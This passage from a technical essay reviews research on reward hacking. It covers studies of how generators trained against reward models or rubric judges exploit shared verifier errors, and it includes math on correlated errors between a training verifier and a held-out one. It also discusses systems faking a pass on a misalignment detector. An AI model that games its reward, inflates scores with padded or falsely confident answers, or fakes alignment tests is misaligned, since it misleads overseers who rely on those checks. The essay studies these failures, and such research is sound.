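The comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference data, because PaLM 2 also had different pretraining and compared two responses instead of scoring each one. PaLM 2's judgments can also be wrong, so some of the decline it measured could be its own error. Still, the result fits the earlier pattern, in which more of the gains on one verifier showed up on another when the two had more in common. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that an earlier test, with two reward models trained on separate halves of the preference data, understated reward hacking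 because both models had the same pretraining data.

### The case for ensembles

Other researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion using a method developed at OpenAI. Measuring how far a reward model's score departs from the truth requires many human judgments, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of them. They then optimised a generator against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

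For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much selection has changed the distribution of outputs. The score peaks at d = α / 2β, and selecting harder after that does harm. They fitted the formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores.

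Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) added ensembles to this method in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They fine-tuned five reward models from one pretrained network on the same data, using a different random seed for each. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. In some experiments, they randomly reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people.

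They compared the mean of the five scores with two cautious rules, one using the lowest score and the other subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The gold score never fell under either cautious rule, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 75% compared with single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall in the gold score but also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original generator. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

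Disagreement among the reward models was a useful signal in this experiment. When Coste and colleagues trained a generator on the mean of the five models' scores, with noisy labels, the variance among those scores rose about two and a half times. When they penalised the variance, it rose by only about 20%. The generator trained on the mean had apparently been exploiting mistakes that the models did not all share.

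### Why the conclusions differ

The gold model is probably the main reason. This kind of experiment treats its score as the truth, but the gold model is a neural network trained on preferences, and it may extrapolate in the same way as the proxies. If all of them overrate a summary of twice the normal length, the experiment records that summary as a real improvement. It can detect only the proxies' mistakes that the gold model doesn't share. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and read the outputs, so they could see the long summaries.

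It also matters whether the errors in the labels are random. Labels reversed at random do not consistently favour any kind of answer, so the models cannot learn a shared bias from them. How each model fits these labels may depend heavily on its random seed, and the models did disagree much more from the start when the labels were noisy. People's mistakes, however, tend to follow patterns, such as favouring confident or longer answers, and every model trained on their choices can learn the same pattern.

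The studies also differed in how strongly they optimised. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate generator almost to convergence for each penalty weight, while Coste and colleagues took measurements during a single training run. At a given distance from the original generator, a shorter run may not have found the highest-scoring outputs, so it may have exploited the reward models less.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show a case in which an ensemble works almost perfectly. An agent in a small simulated world earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. It spent nearly all its time there while the reward model was learning, so there was little data about the other room. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained a new agent from scratch on its scores.

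With a single reward model, some new agents earned almost no true reward, because the model gave high scores to places in the room where it had little data. With an average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. Each model had overrated different places, so averaging largely cancelled out the errors.

It probably helped that these networks received a separate input for each position in the room. A network had little basis for applying what it learned about one position to another, so its scores for unvisited positions depended mostly on chance. Language models represent answers by features such as length and tone, which carry over to new answers. These shared features let the models judge text they have never seen, but also let several models make the same mistake about it. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helped in their small worlds may not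 help on larger tasks.

### Cheaper ensembles and different base models

Pretraining several language models is expensive, so much of the later work has looked for cheaper ensembles. The methods surveyed in *UMM-RM* (2025) include one network with several output layers, sets of small add-on modules for a single network, and averages of several models' parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a reward model with three output layers reduced overoptimisation. However, its gold model was a larger model from the same family, so the test could easily have missed mistakes common to that family. These designs save money by sharing most of the network, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with less in common made better ensembles.

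Developers can vary pretraining without doing it themselves by starting from language models that other companies have released. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". An earlier study included two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Llama ranked "Freedom" first, and the one built on Gemma ranked "Love" first.

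The researchers found the same difference in the base language models before any preference training. It persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. A held-out reward model built on the same base as the training verifier is therefore likely to share some of the verifier's biases, even if the two were trained on different preference data. But neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, so these results don't show that a reward model with a different base would catch more bad answers.

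Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, built on three kinds of base model, for actual errors. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly over the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". All five also favoured wrong answers that a user had suggested, on 24% to 63% of the questions where they ranked the right answer first without the suggestion.

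These rates don't show how often the models would fail on the same question. If they applied to one set of questions, all five models could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 24% of them, and independent errors would give about 1%. Even so, a generator that learned to sound certain and agree with the user would exploit a weakness present in every model tested.

The five models had different biases about length. The oldest favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them so strongly that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this penalty to training data curated to remove the preference for length. A newer model might therefore catch padding that the oldest one rewards, but its bias would also make it reject some good answers.

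Afrin and Shihab audited five reward models built on different base models, using them to choose among 32 solutions to school mathematics problems. Combining all five models' scores raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points over the average single model. None of the more complex rules for combining scores was clearly better than taking the mean. Only 3% of the generator's solutions were correct, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

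When there is no answer key, researchers often measure the models' errors by treating another judge's assessments as correct. Afrin and Shihab point out that this judge's mistakes then appear in every model's measured error and look like a shared bias. They propose using two judges whose mistakes are unrelated. When they compared two judges from different model families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

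### A panel from four developers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a generator against four language models from different developers. Each model estimated the probability that a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, without seeing the right answer. The reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, which gives a lot of weight to an estimate near zero. If three models estimate 99% and the fourth estimates 0.1%, the reward is about the same as if all four had estimated 18%.

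The generator's accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned stock forms of reasoning that most of the four models accepted even when the solution was wrong. When Rentschler and Roberts trained a generator using only its own judgments as the reward, it behaved similarly, making empty claims that its answer was the only logical conclusion and repeating the final answer. Developing the four models separately did not prevent the fall in accuracy, though the models were small and the result may not hold for stronger judges.

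Adding outside information helped more than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy remained stable through long training. When they included it in only 1%, accuracy declined slightly.

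## What selecting on one verifier does to the score of another

A search can raise a held-out verifier's scores without using that verifier. If world models A and B overrate some of the same plans, a search for the plans that A rates highest will also select plans that B overrates. The correlation between their errors determines how much of the inflation in A's scores also appears in B's. A short calculation gives this amount, whether the verifiers give scores or only accept or reject plans.

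### Verifiers that accept or reject

Suppose that A and B each wrongly accept a share a of bad plans, and that phi is the correlation between their false accepts. By the definition of phi, both accept a share a² + phi × a(1 − a) of bad plans. Dividing by a gives the formula used earlier for the share of A's false accepts that B repeats:

P(B accepts | bad, A accepts) = a + phi × (1 − a).

With a = 0.05 and phi = 0.39, B passes 0.05 + 0.39 × 0.95 = 0.42, or 42%, of the bad plans that A passed, rather than 5%. The 0.39 is an illustrative value from Kohli's panel of language models, and phi could be higher or lower for two world models.

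When a is small, phi accounts for almost all of the result. If better training cut both models' false-accept rates from 5% to 1% and left phi unchanged, A would pass fewer bad plans, but B would still pass 40% of the ones A passed.

The same correlation makes a series of tests less effective. In the earlier example of 100 training ideas, a second, independent test raised the chance that a passing system is good from 50% to 90%. If the two tests' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the second test passes about 4 of the 9 bad systems that passed the first, and the chance rises only to about two thirds.

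A verifier's accuracy isn't enough to tell how much of its error a second verifier would repeat. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberately damaged graders chose among 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions. A perfect grader found a right answer to 77.2% of the questions. Flipping 10% of its verdicts at random lowered this to 53.1%. A grader that checked only the format of the answers scored 21.3%, no better than choosing at random. A second grader with its own random flips would reject nine in ten of the wrong answers that got past the first, whereas a second format checker would reject none of the wrong answers that the first format checker accepted.

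### Verifiers that give scores

Let V be a plan's true value, and suppose A's score is V + E₁ and B's score is V + E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are their errors. V and both errors are normally distributed with an average of zero. The errors are unrelated to V, have equal variances, and have a correlation of r with each other.

When normally distributed quantities add up to a total, the expected size of each one, given the total, is proportional to its covariance with the total. If A gives the winning plan a score of s, then

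expected V = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

expected E₁ = s × Var(E) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

expected E₂ = s × r × Var(E) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

The third line is r times the second, so B's inflation is r times A's. If A's and B's errors have different variances, the factor is r times the standard deviation of B's errors divided by that of A's. For a given r, the score of a held-out verifier with smaller errors is therefore inflated less.

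Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the underlying result for best-of-n sampling. They split the score not used for selection into a part proportional to the selection score and a remainder independent of it. Selection depends only on the first part, so the remainder averages zero among the winners, as it does among all candidates. They apply this to true quality, but the proof works for any score not used for selection, including a held-out verifier's. In their simulations, the average result was always within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula's prediction.

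Suppose that V, E₁ and E₂ each have a variance of 1, that r is 0.4, and that the planner keeps the best of 1,000 plans. A's scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's average score from A is 4.58. Half of that, 2.29, is true value and the other half is inflation. B's score for the same plan is inflated by 0.4 × 2.29 = 0.92 on average, which brings it to 3.21.

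| Plans searched | A's score | B's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.52 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.48 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.21 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 3.81 | 2.72 |

B's inflation grows from about 0.4 to 1.1 as the search gets larger, although the planner never queries B. If the firm requires a true value of at least 3, the best of 1,000 plans meets that requirement by B's average score but not in true value.

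B's score is a biased measurement of the winning plan's true value, but it is still informative. Once A's score is known, the remaining variance in a plan's true value is 0.5. Adding B's score reduces it to 0.41, while adding the score of a verifier with independent errors would reduce it to 0.33. So B provides about half the reduction that an independent verifier would.

### What the transfer ratio measures

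Researchers usually report held-out scores as gains. The transfer ratio is the gain measured by the held-out verifier divided by the gain measured by the training verifier. Let t be the share of the training verifier's gain that is real. The held-out verifier registers all of the real gain plus a fraction r of the rest, so

transfer ratio = t + r(1 − t).

In the example, t is 0.50 and the transfer ratio is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70. A developer who mistook this ratio for the real share would conclude that 70% of the gain was genuine when only half was. The ratio is 0.70 in every row of the table, so searching harder doesn't reveal the error.

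To recover t from a measured ratio, the developer also needs r:

t = (transfer ratio − r) / (1 − r).

When Eisenstein and colleagues selected on one reward model, the score from another with a different pretraining seed rose by 76% of the apparent gain. If this statistical model applied to their reward models, the real share of that gain would be 76% with independent errors, 60% with an error correlation (r) of 0.4, and 40% with an r of 0.6.

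Using a different verifier for evaluation is still better than using the same one twice. *Flash-BoN* (2026), a paper on image generation, warns that using a single metric for both selection and evaluation can reward images that score well because of the metric's biases instead of because they match the prompt. Using the same verifier twice corresponds to r = 1 in the formula, where the ratio is always 1 and gives no information about t.

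In the normal model, t + r(1 − t) is also the correlation between A's and B's scores on unselected plans. The engineers could therefore predict the transfer ratio from that correlation, without running a search. If the measured ratio is far from the prediction, the normal model is wrong in some way that matters for selection.

The normal model is often wrong. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a verifier whose scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with true quality on small programs. The model predicts that selecting with this verifier yields half the gain of a perfect one, but with 4,096 candidates it yielded only about a third. Language-model judges did better than the model predicts. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with true quality, but selecting with them yielded 74% of a perfect verifier's gain with 32 candidates.

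One problem is that best-of-n depends only on how the training verifier ranks the candidates. Stretching the top of its scale would change the ordinary correlation without changing which candidate is selected. Reddy M and Karmakar therefore switched to a formula based on ranks, which predicted the judges' results with a median error of about 4%. But the formula still assumes that the two rankings are related the way normal variables are, and verifiers that miss the same errors can violate that assumption.

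### One flawed plan in a thousand

Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has a flaw, such as a route through the glass partition, that adds 10 points to both models' scores. Assume, generously, that the flaw doesn't change the plan's true value. All other errors are independent, with a variance of 1 as before.

The flaw adds about 0.1 to the variance of each model's errors and the same amount to their covariance. The overall error correlation is therefore 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. An engineer who measured it on ordinary plans would think the two models were nearly independent. A sample of 1,000 plans has a 37% chance of including none with the flaw, and the measured correlation would then be close to zero.

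A best-of-1,000 search has a 63% chance of including at least one flawed plan. Verifier A gives such a plan about 10 points and the best of the others about 4.6, so the search nearly always selects a flawed plan when there is one. Verifier B also gives it about 10 points and approves it, although its true value is barely higher than a randomly chosen plan's.

Averaged over many searches, A's score is 8.3, B's is 7.3, and the true value is 1.0. Without the flaw, the true value would be 2.29. The normal formula with r = 0.09 predicts an inflation of 0.2 in B's score, but the actual inflation is 6.3. The transfer ratio is 0.88, although only 0.12 of A's gain is real.

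The correlation between the two models' scores on ordinary plans is 0.52, so the gain transfers much better than the normal model predicts. That discrepancy is the only sign of trouble in the scores, and a developer could easily mistake it for good news. Using ranks would not reveal the problem, because one plan in 1,000 hardly affects a rank correlation. A trial with a smaller search could also miss it, since only about one in ten searches of 100 plans would encounter the flaw.

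If the flaw had fooled only A, a flawed plan would still win 63% of the searches, but B would give it a score close to zero and the engineers would see that something was wrong.

The example holds even if the generator isn't trying to deceive anyone. Reddy M and Karmakar prompted a language model to write programs that would fool a judge, and it failed to raise the judge's scores. But selecting from honestly written programs produced cases where the judge's score exceeded the measured result by 0.53.

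### Tail dependence

Tail dependence describes how strongly variables tend to reach extreme values together. For verifiers A and B, it is the chance that a plan among the fraction q that A overrates most is also among the fraction q that B overrates most, as q shrinks towards zero. For normal errors, this chance falls to zero whenever the correlation r is below 1. The table compares normal errors with the shared flaw.

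| Plans that A overrates most | Also in B's top group: normal errors, r = 0.4 | Also in B's top group: shared flaw, r = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 19% | 7% |
| Top 1% | 9% | 11% |
| Top 0.1% | 3% | nearly 100% |

At the 5% level, the models with the shared flaw look more independent. But a search through 1,000 plans reaches the bottom row, where these models make almost exactly the same mistakes. By the strict definition, the flaw example has no tail dependence either, because the flawed plans' errors differ from one another only by independent noise. The tail-dependence limit is therefore less useful to the engineers than the overlap at the depth their search reaches.

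The table also shows that r and phi are not interchangeable. If each model wrongly accepts the 5% of bad plans that it overrates most, normally distributed errors with an r of 0.4 correspond to a phi of only 0.15.

### When one error can outweigh everything else

The possible size of the errors matters, as well as whether they coincide. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

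Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study selection on a reward model's score. They write the score as the true value plus an error, keep only candidates that score above a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value of the surviving candidates falls back to that of unselected ones as selection becomes stricter. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper bound, the average true value rises without limit. This is because a very high score usually combines a good candidate with a favourable error when tails are light, but more likely comes from a single enormous error when they are heavy, and such an error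 is as likely to occur on a mediocre candidate as on a good one.

These theorems concern one verifier, A, but they also have implications for a second, B. If only A makes the enormous errors, B gives ordinary scores to what A selected, and the held-out check works better than the normal model suggests. If B makes the same enormous errors, its score rises with A's while the true value stays flat. The more the errors are concentrated in rare extremes, the more the check depends on whether B shares those extreme errors.

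Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores were close to normally distributed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found only modest scores. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but a sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss a flaw that occurs once in 100,000.

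Light-tailed errors are also not enough for safety. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually fell under heavy optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think it happened because the errors weren't independent. They give an example in which the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates and noisy only for middling ones, whose true value is between −1 and 1. The noise averages zero and has light tails. But middling candidates with lucky errors are far more common than excellent ones, so the candidates that pass a high threshold are mostly middling.

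*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and finds that the effect of optimisation depends on how the two are related as well as on the tails of the distributions. In one case, where large errors occur mainly when the goal is low, optimisation drives the goal to zero and, surprisingly, does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

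### Retrying after a rejection

So far, the separation premise has held, because the planner used only A's scores. Developers often weaken it by doing something with a rejection. Suppose that B wrongly passes 5% of bad plans, and that the engineers respond to each rejection by running the planner again. If every plan is bad and the attempts are independent, the chance that B passes at least one of ten is

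1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If B passes 42% of the bad plans that fooled A, as in the first calculation, three attempts are enough for an 80% chance.

The attempts may not be independent. A planner that keeps returning almost the same plan gets almost the same verdict, so retrying adds little risk. But engineers who study each rejection and adjust the planner may raise the chance of a false accept with each attempt. If that chance starts at 5% and rises by 5 percentage points per attempt, B has a 97% chance of passing at least one of ten bad plans.

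The 40% applies only if the planner never produces a good plan. When some plans are good, retrying also gives the good ones more chances to pass. For a single job with a fixed share of good plans, an accepted plan is equally likely to be bad whether it passed on the first attempt or the tenth.

When tasks differ in difficulty, the share of false accepts, meaning wrong answers that pass the verifier, can rise with the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this with programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Language models kept writing programs until one passed a limited set of unit tests, and the researchers then ran a much more thorough set. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts were on hard tasks, where a program that passed the limited tests was more likely to be wrong.

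Suppose 80% of plans are good on 90% of the warehouse's jobs, and no plan is good on the other 10%. B passes 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. The share of accepted plans that are bad is 2% with one attempt per job and 5.5% with up to ten. A plan that first passes on the tenth attempt is almost certainly bad, because a job where most plans are good would have produced an accepted plan much earlier. The engineers therefore need to know how many attempts came before a pass.

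More attempts can make the overall outcome worse even if they are free. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a false accept at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. When they set the harm high enough, it was best to make no attempts. Weaker models also had more false accepts, so on some tasks no amount of resampling could match the accuracy of one attempt by a stronger model.

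*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading of solutions with manual checks. Automatic grading overstated accuracy regardless of how many solutions the models sampled, and false positives were more common on harder problems.

### Validating against a detector and training against it

The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that retrying until a test passes is safer than training against the test, even though retrying is a form of selection. In its example, saving the test for the end raised the chance that a passing system is good from about 10% to 50%.

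The post explains the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers, asks them to translate a sentence, and gives the money to the first who can. Her winner probably speaks French, because the strangers didn't know about the test beforehand. Bob puts up a poster around the corner from where he stands, announcing the prize and the sentence. Anyone who reads it has a reason to look up the translation and can do so before reaching him, so his winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

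The post concedes that the advantage depends on how common good systems are and how much more likely they are to pass. If only 1% of systems are good and good ones are just twice as likely to pass, saving the test raises the chance of ending up with a good one to only 2%. One reader objected that the training ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, since the problem may be easy enough for many ideas to work or too hard for any of them.

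That objection makes the test resemble the warehouse's mixture of jobs. Suppose that either 20% of ideas work or none do, with equal probability. On average, 10% of ideas still work, and a system that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being good. But if five systems fail before one passes, the one that passes has only a 34% chance of being good, because five failures are evidence that none of the ideas work.

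The reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, makes the same point about repeated failures and also questions the main claim. It starts from Bayes' rule:

odds of good after a pass = odds of good before the test × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad).

Training against the test changes both factors on the right. It makes bad systems more likely to pass, but it might also make good systems more common. In the example, passing the held-out test multiplies the odds that a system is good by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1. If training against the test made it useless, that training would have to raise the share of good systems from 10% to 50% to do as well. According to the reply, this is possible if early training on the test shapes a system's values before the system can fake a pass.

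When the test is saved for the end, only 18% of systems pass, so developers need five or six complete training runs on average to get one that does. In the reply's hypothetical, each run costs $10 billion, and a developer with money for only one might prefer to train against the test.

The posts disagree about how to produce a good system, and Bayes' rule can't settle the disagreement without evidence about what training on the test does. But they agree about measurement. The reply advises anyone who only wants to measure a system to keep the measure out of training, and warns that training on very similar measures can spoil the original measure too.

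The correlation between two tests' errors gives a rough idea of how much training against one spoils the other. Suppose that 10% of systems are good and that each test has a 10% error rate. Developers train against the first test until every system passes it, and hold out the second. Assume that training doesn't change the share of good systems, and that the bad systems that learn to pass the first test resemble those that would have passed it anyway. If the tests' errors are independent, a system that passes the second test has a 50% chance of being good. If the errors have a correlation (phi) of 0.39, the second test passes 45% of the bad systems, and the chance falls to about 18%.

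## Experiments that score a generator with verifiers it was not trained against

Researchers can test a held-out verifier directly by optimising a generator against one verifier, scoring the result with another, and then comparing both scores with the ground truth. Most published tests leave out the last step. Without it, a gain on both verifiers may be due to an error they share.

Wan and colleagues give a procedure for the first two steps that they wrote for robots but that would work for any generator. At each checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training), engineers take the attempts that the training verifier passed and report the fraction rejected by a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. The engineers also report the transfer ratio between the first and last checkpoints. Wan and colleagues want the panel's gain and the training verifier's gain reported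 beside the ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training verifier's gain is small. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the training verifier's score rose.

The rejected fraction is easy to mistake for the failure rate. Suppose the training verifier passes 100 attempts, of which 50 are failures. A panel that passes 95% of good attempts and 42% of bad ones, like verifier B in the example with a phi of 0.39, rejects about 29 of the failures and two or three of the successes. The engineers would report that the panel rejected 32% of the attempts, although half had failed. To correct the figure, they would need the panel's error rates on these attempts, which they could measure only by knowing some of the true outcomes.

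The survey by Wan and colleagues proposes a separate metric for how much the training verifier's error rate changes between the first and last checkpoints. Engineers label attempts from both checkpoints in the same way and compare the verifier's error rate on each set. The same comparison with a held-out verifier would test the premise that its error rate stays stable.

### Two halves of the preference data

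Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of this test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human preference data in two and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained language models of several sizes against a 52-billion-parameter reward model from one half and scored them throughout training with reward models from the other.

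The two sets of scores diverged as the rewards rose. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that reward models are easier to exploit at high scores. They noted that having people compare the language models' answers at different stages of training would be more rigorous, but slow and expensive.

They also called the experiment inconclusive, because the two reward models might fail in correlated ways. When both scores rose together, before the divergence, the language models may have improved, or they may have learned something that both reward models overrated. This is the experiment that Eisenstein and colleagues suspected of understating reward hacking.

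### A panel of three frontier judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a test with a much stronger held-out verifier. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a weighted list of criteria, such as naming at least three symptoms. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer medical and science questions. In each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier for one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B for another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the scores came from the judges. Before training, GPT-4o-mini credited the generator with about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science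 criteria that the panel's majority rejected. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were about 5% in both subjects.

The table shows the panel's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the generators trained with GPT-4o-mini.

| Training step | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 |

The panel's scores for both generators rose somewhat, then fell slightly. Scores from GPT-4o-mini, the training verifier, rose much more and peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so a developer who watched only those scores would have had no reason to stop training. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training verifier, its scores stayed close to the panel's.

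Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training verifier since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In medical runs against GPT-4o-mini, the share rose about as much for generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the 7-billion-parameter one.

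Some of the rise could occur without exploitation. A judge that gives slightly inconsistent verdicts will newly credit some criteria by mistake at every checkpoint. Once the generator stops improving, there are fewer correct new credits, so mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But this can't explain the falling panel scores.

The results were similar on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored the responses using rubrics written by physicians. The medical generator trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

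### How well the panel matched human experts

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts, who had judged about 3,200 pairs of answer and criterion in each subject. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, a score that gives passes and fails equal weight and is 100 for a perfect match.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
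| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel, unanimous verdict | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agreed with the experts clearly more closely than GPT-4o-mini did, which supports the finding that this weak verifier gave too much credit. But the panel agreed with them barely more closely than GPT-OSS-120B did, so these figures give little reason to assume that the panel was right when it rejected a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B had newly credited.

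The experts had also judged answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had trained against any of these verifiers. The comparison therefore measures the panel's accuracy on ordinary answers. The stability premise requires the panel to be equally accurate on the answers produced by 450 steps of optimisation, which the comparison doesn't test.

The panel members may share mistakes too. On the untrained generator's answers, each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. That looks much higher than their agreement with the experts, although the two figures come from different measures and different answers.

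The researchers used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 of the training verifiers' mistakes by type. In 36% of cases, the verifier had credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it had treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it had accepted something related but less specific. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. If better judges make fewer mistakes of the same kinds, the panel's remaining mistakes may also be of these kinds.

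Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second verifier. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely the same answers would have been without the rubric. Within each run, this gap shrank as the panel's score rose, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training without paying for three frontier judges. But the gap measures how well the generator has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal faults in the rubric.

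### A rubric that every judge shared

The rubrics did have a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical generator trained with GPT-OSS-120B against those from the original, untrained model. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric. Training raised the average completeness rating from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

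About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. So a long answer that mentions everything relevant can earn most of the marks even if some of its claims are false.

This shows how three judges from different developers can confirm a gain that they would reject under a different rubric. None of the judges was used in training, but all three applied the rubric that was. The warehouse equivalent would be a checklist that covers whether the crate reached the dock but not whether the robot damaged it. Engineers could run the checklist in any number of world models and get correct answers from all of them while the robot damaged crates.

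The judgments made without the rubric could also be wrong. The researchers did not compare them with human preferences, and the prompt told the judges to count false claims and penalise padding, which would have put long answers at a disadvantage. Patients or doctors might value completeness more. Still, a developer who used the panel only with the rubric would not have discovered the disagreement between the two sets of judgments.

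### A held-out score that falls

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, held out the rubrics as well as the judge. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using medical and science rubrics from the same collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Every 20 training steps, they tested the generator on questions from other benchmarks, with different rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run.

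On medical questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, so the transfer ratio was negative from step 240 onwards. On science questions, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% and had fallen by about 22 points by step 600.

The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising even though these rubrics were new to the generator. The generator had apparently learned ways of writing that GPT-4o-mini credits under many different rubrics. When Yang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts on individual criteria at step 600, they found that GPT-4o-mini gave credit and Claude did not on 41.5% of the medical criteria, while the reverse happened on only 2.5%.

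Nobody compared Claude's scores with human judgments. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that Claude's errors could still have changed as the generator's writing changed. For example, Claude might have underrated a style that the generator gradually adopted.

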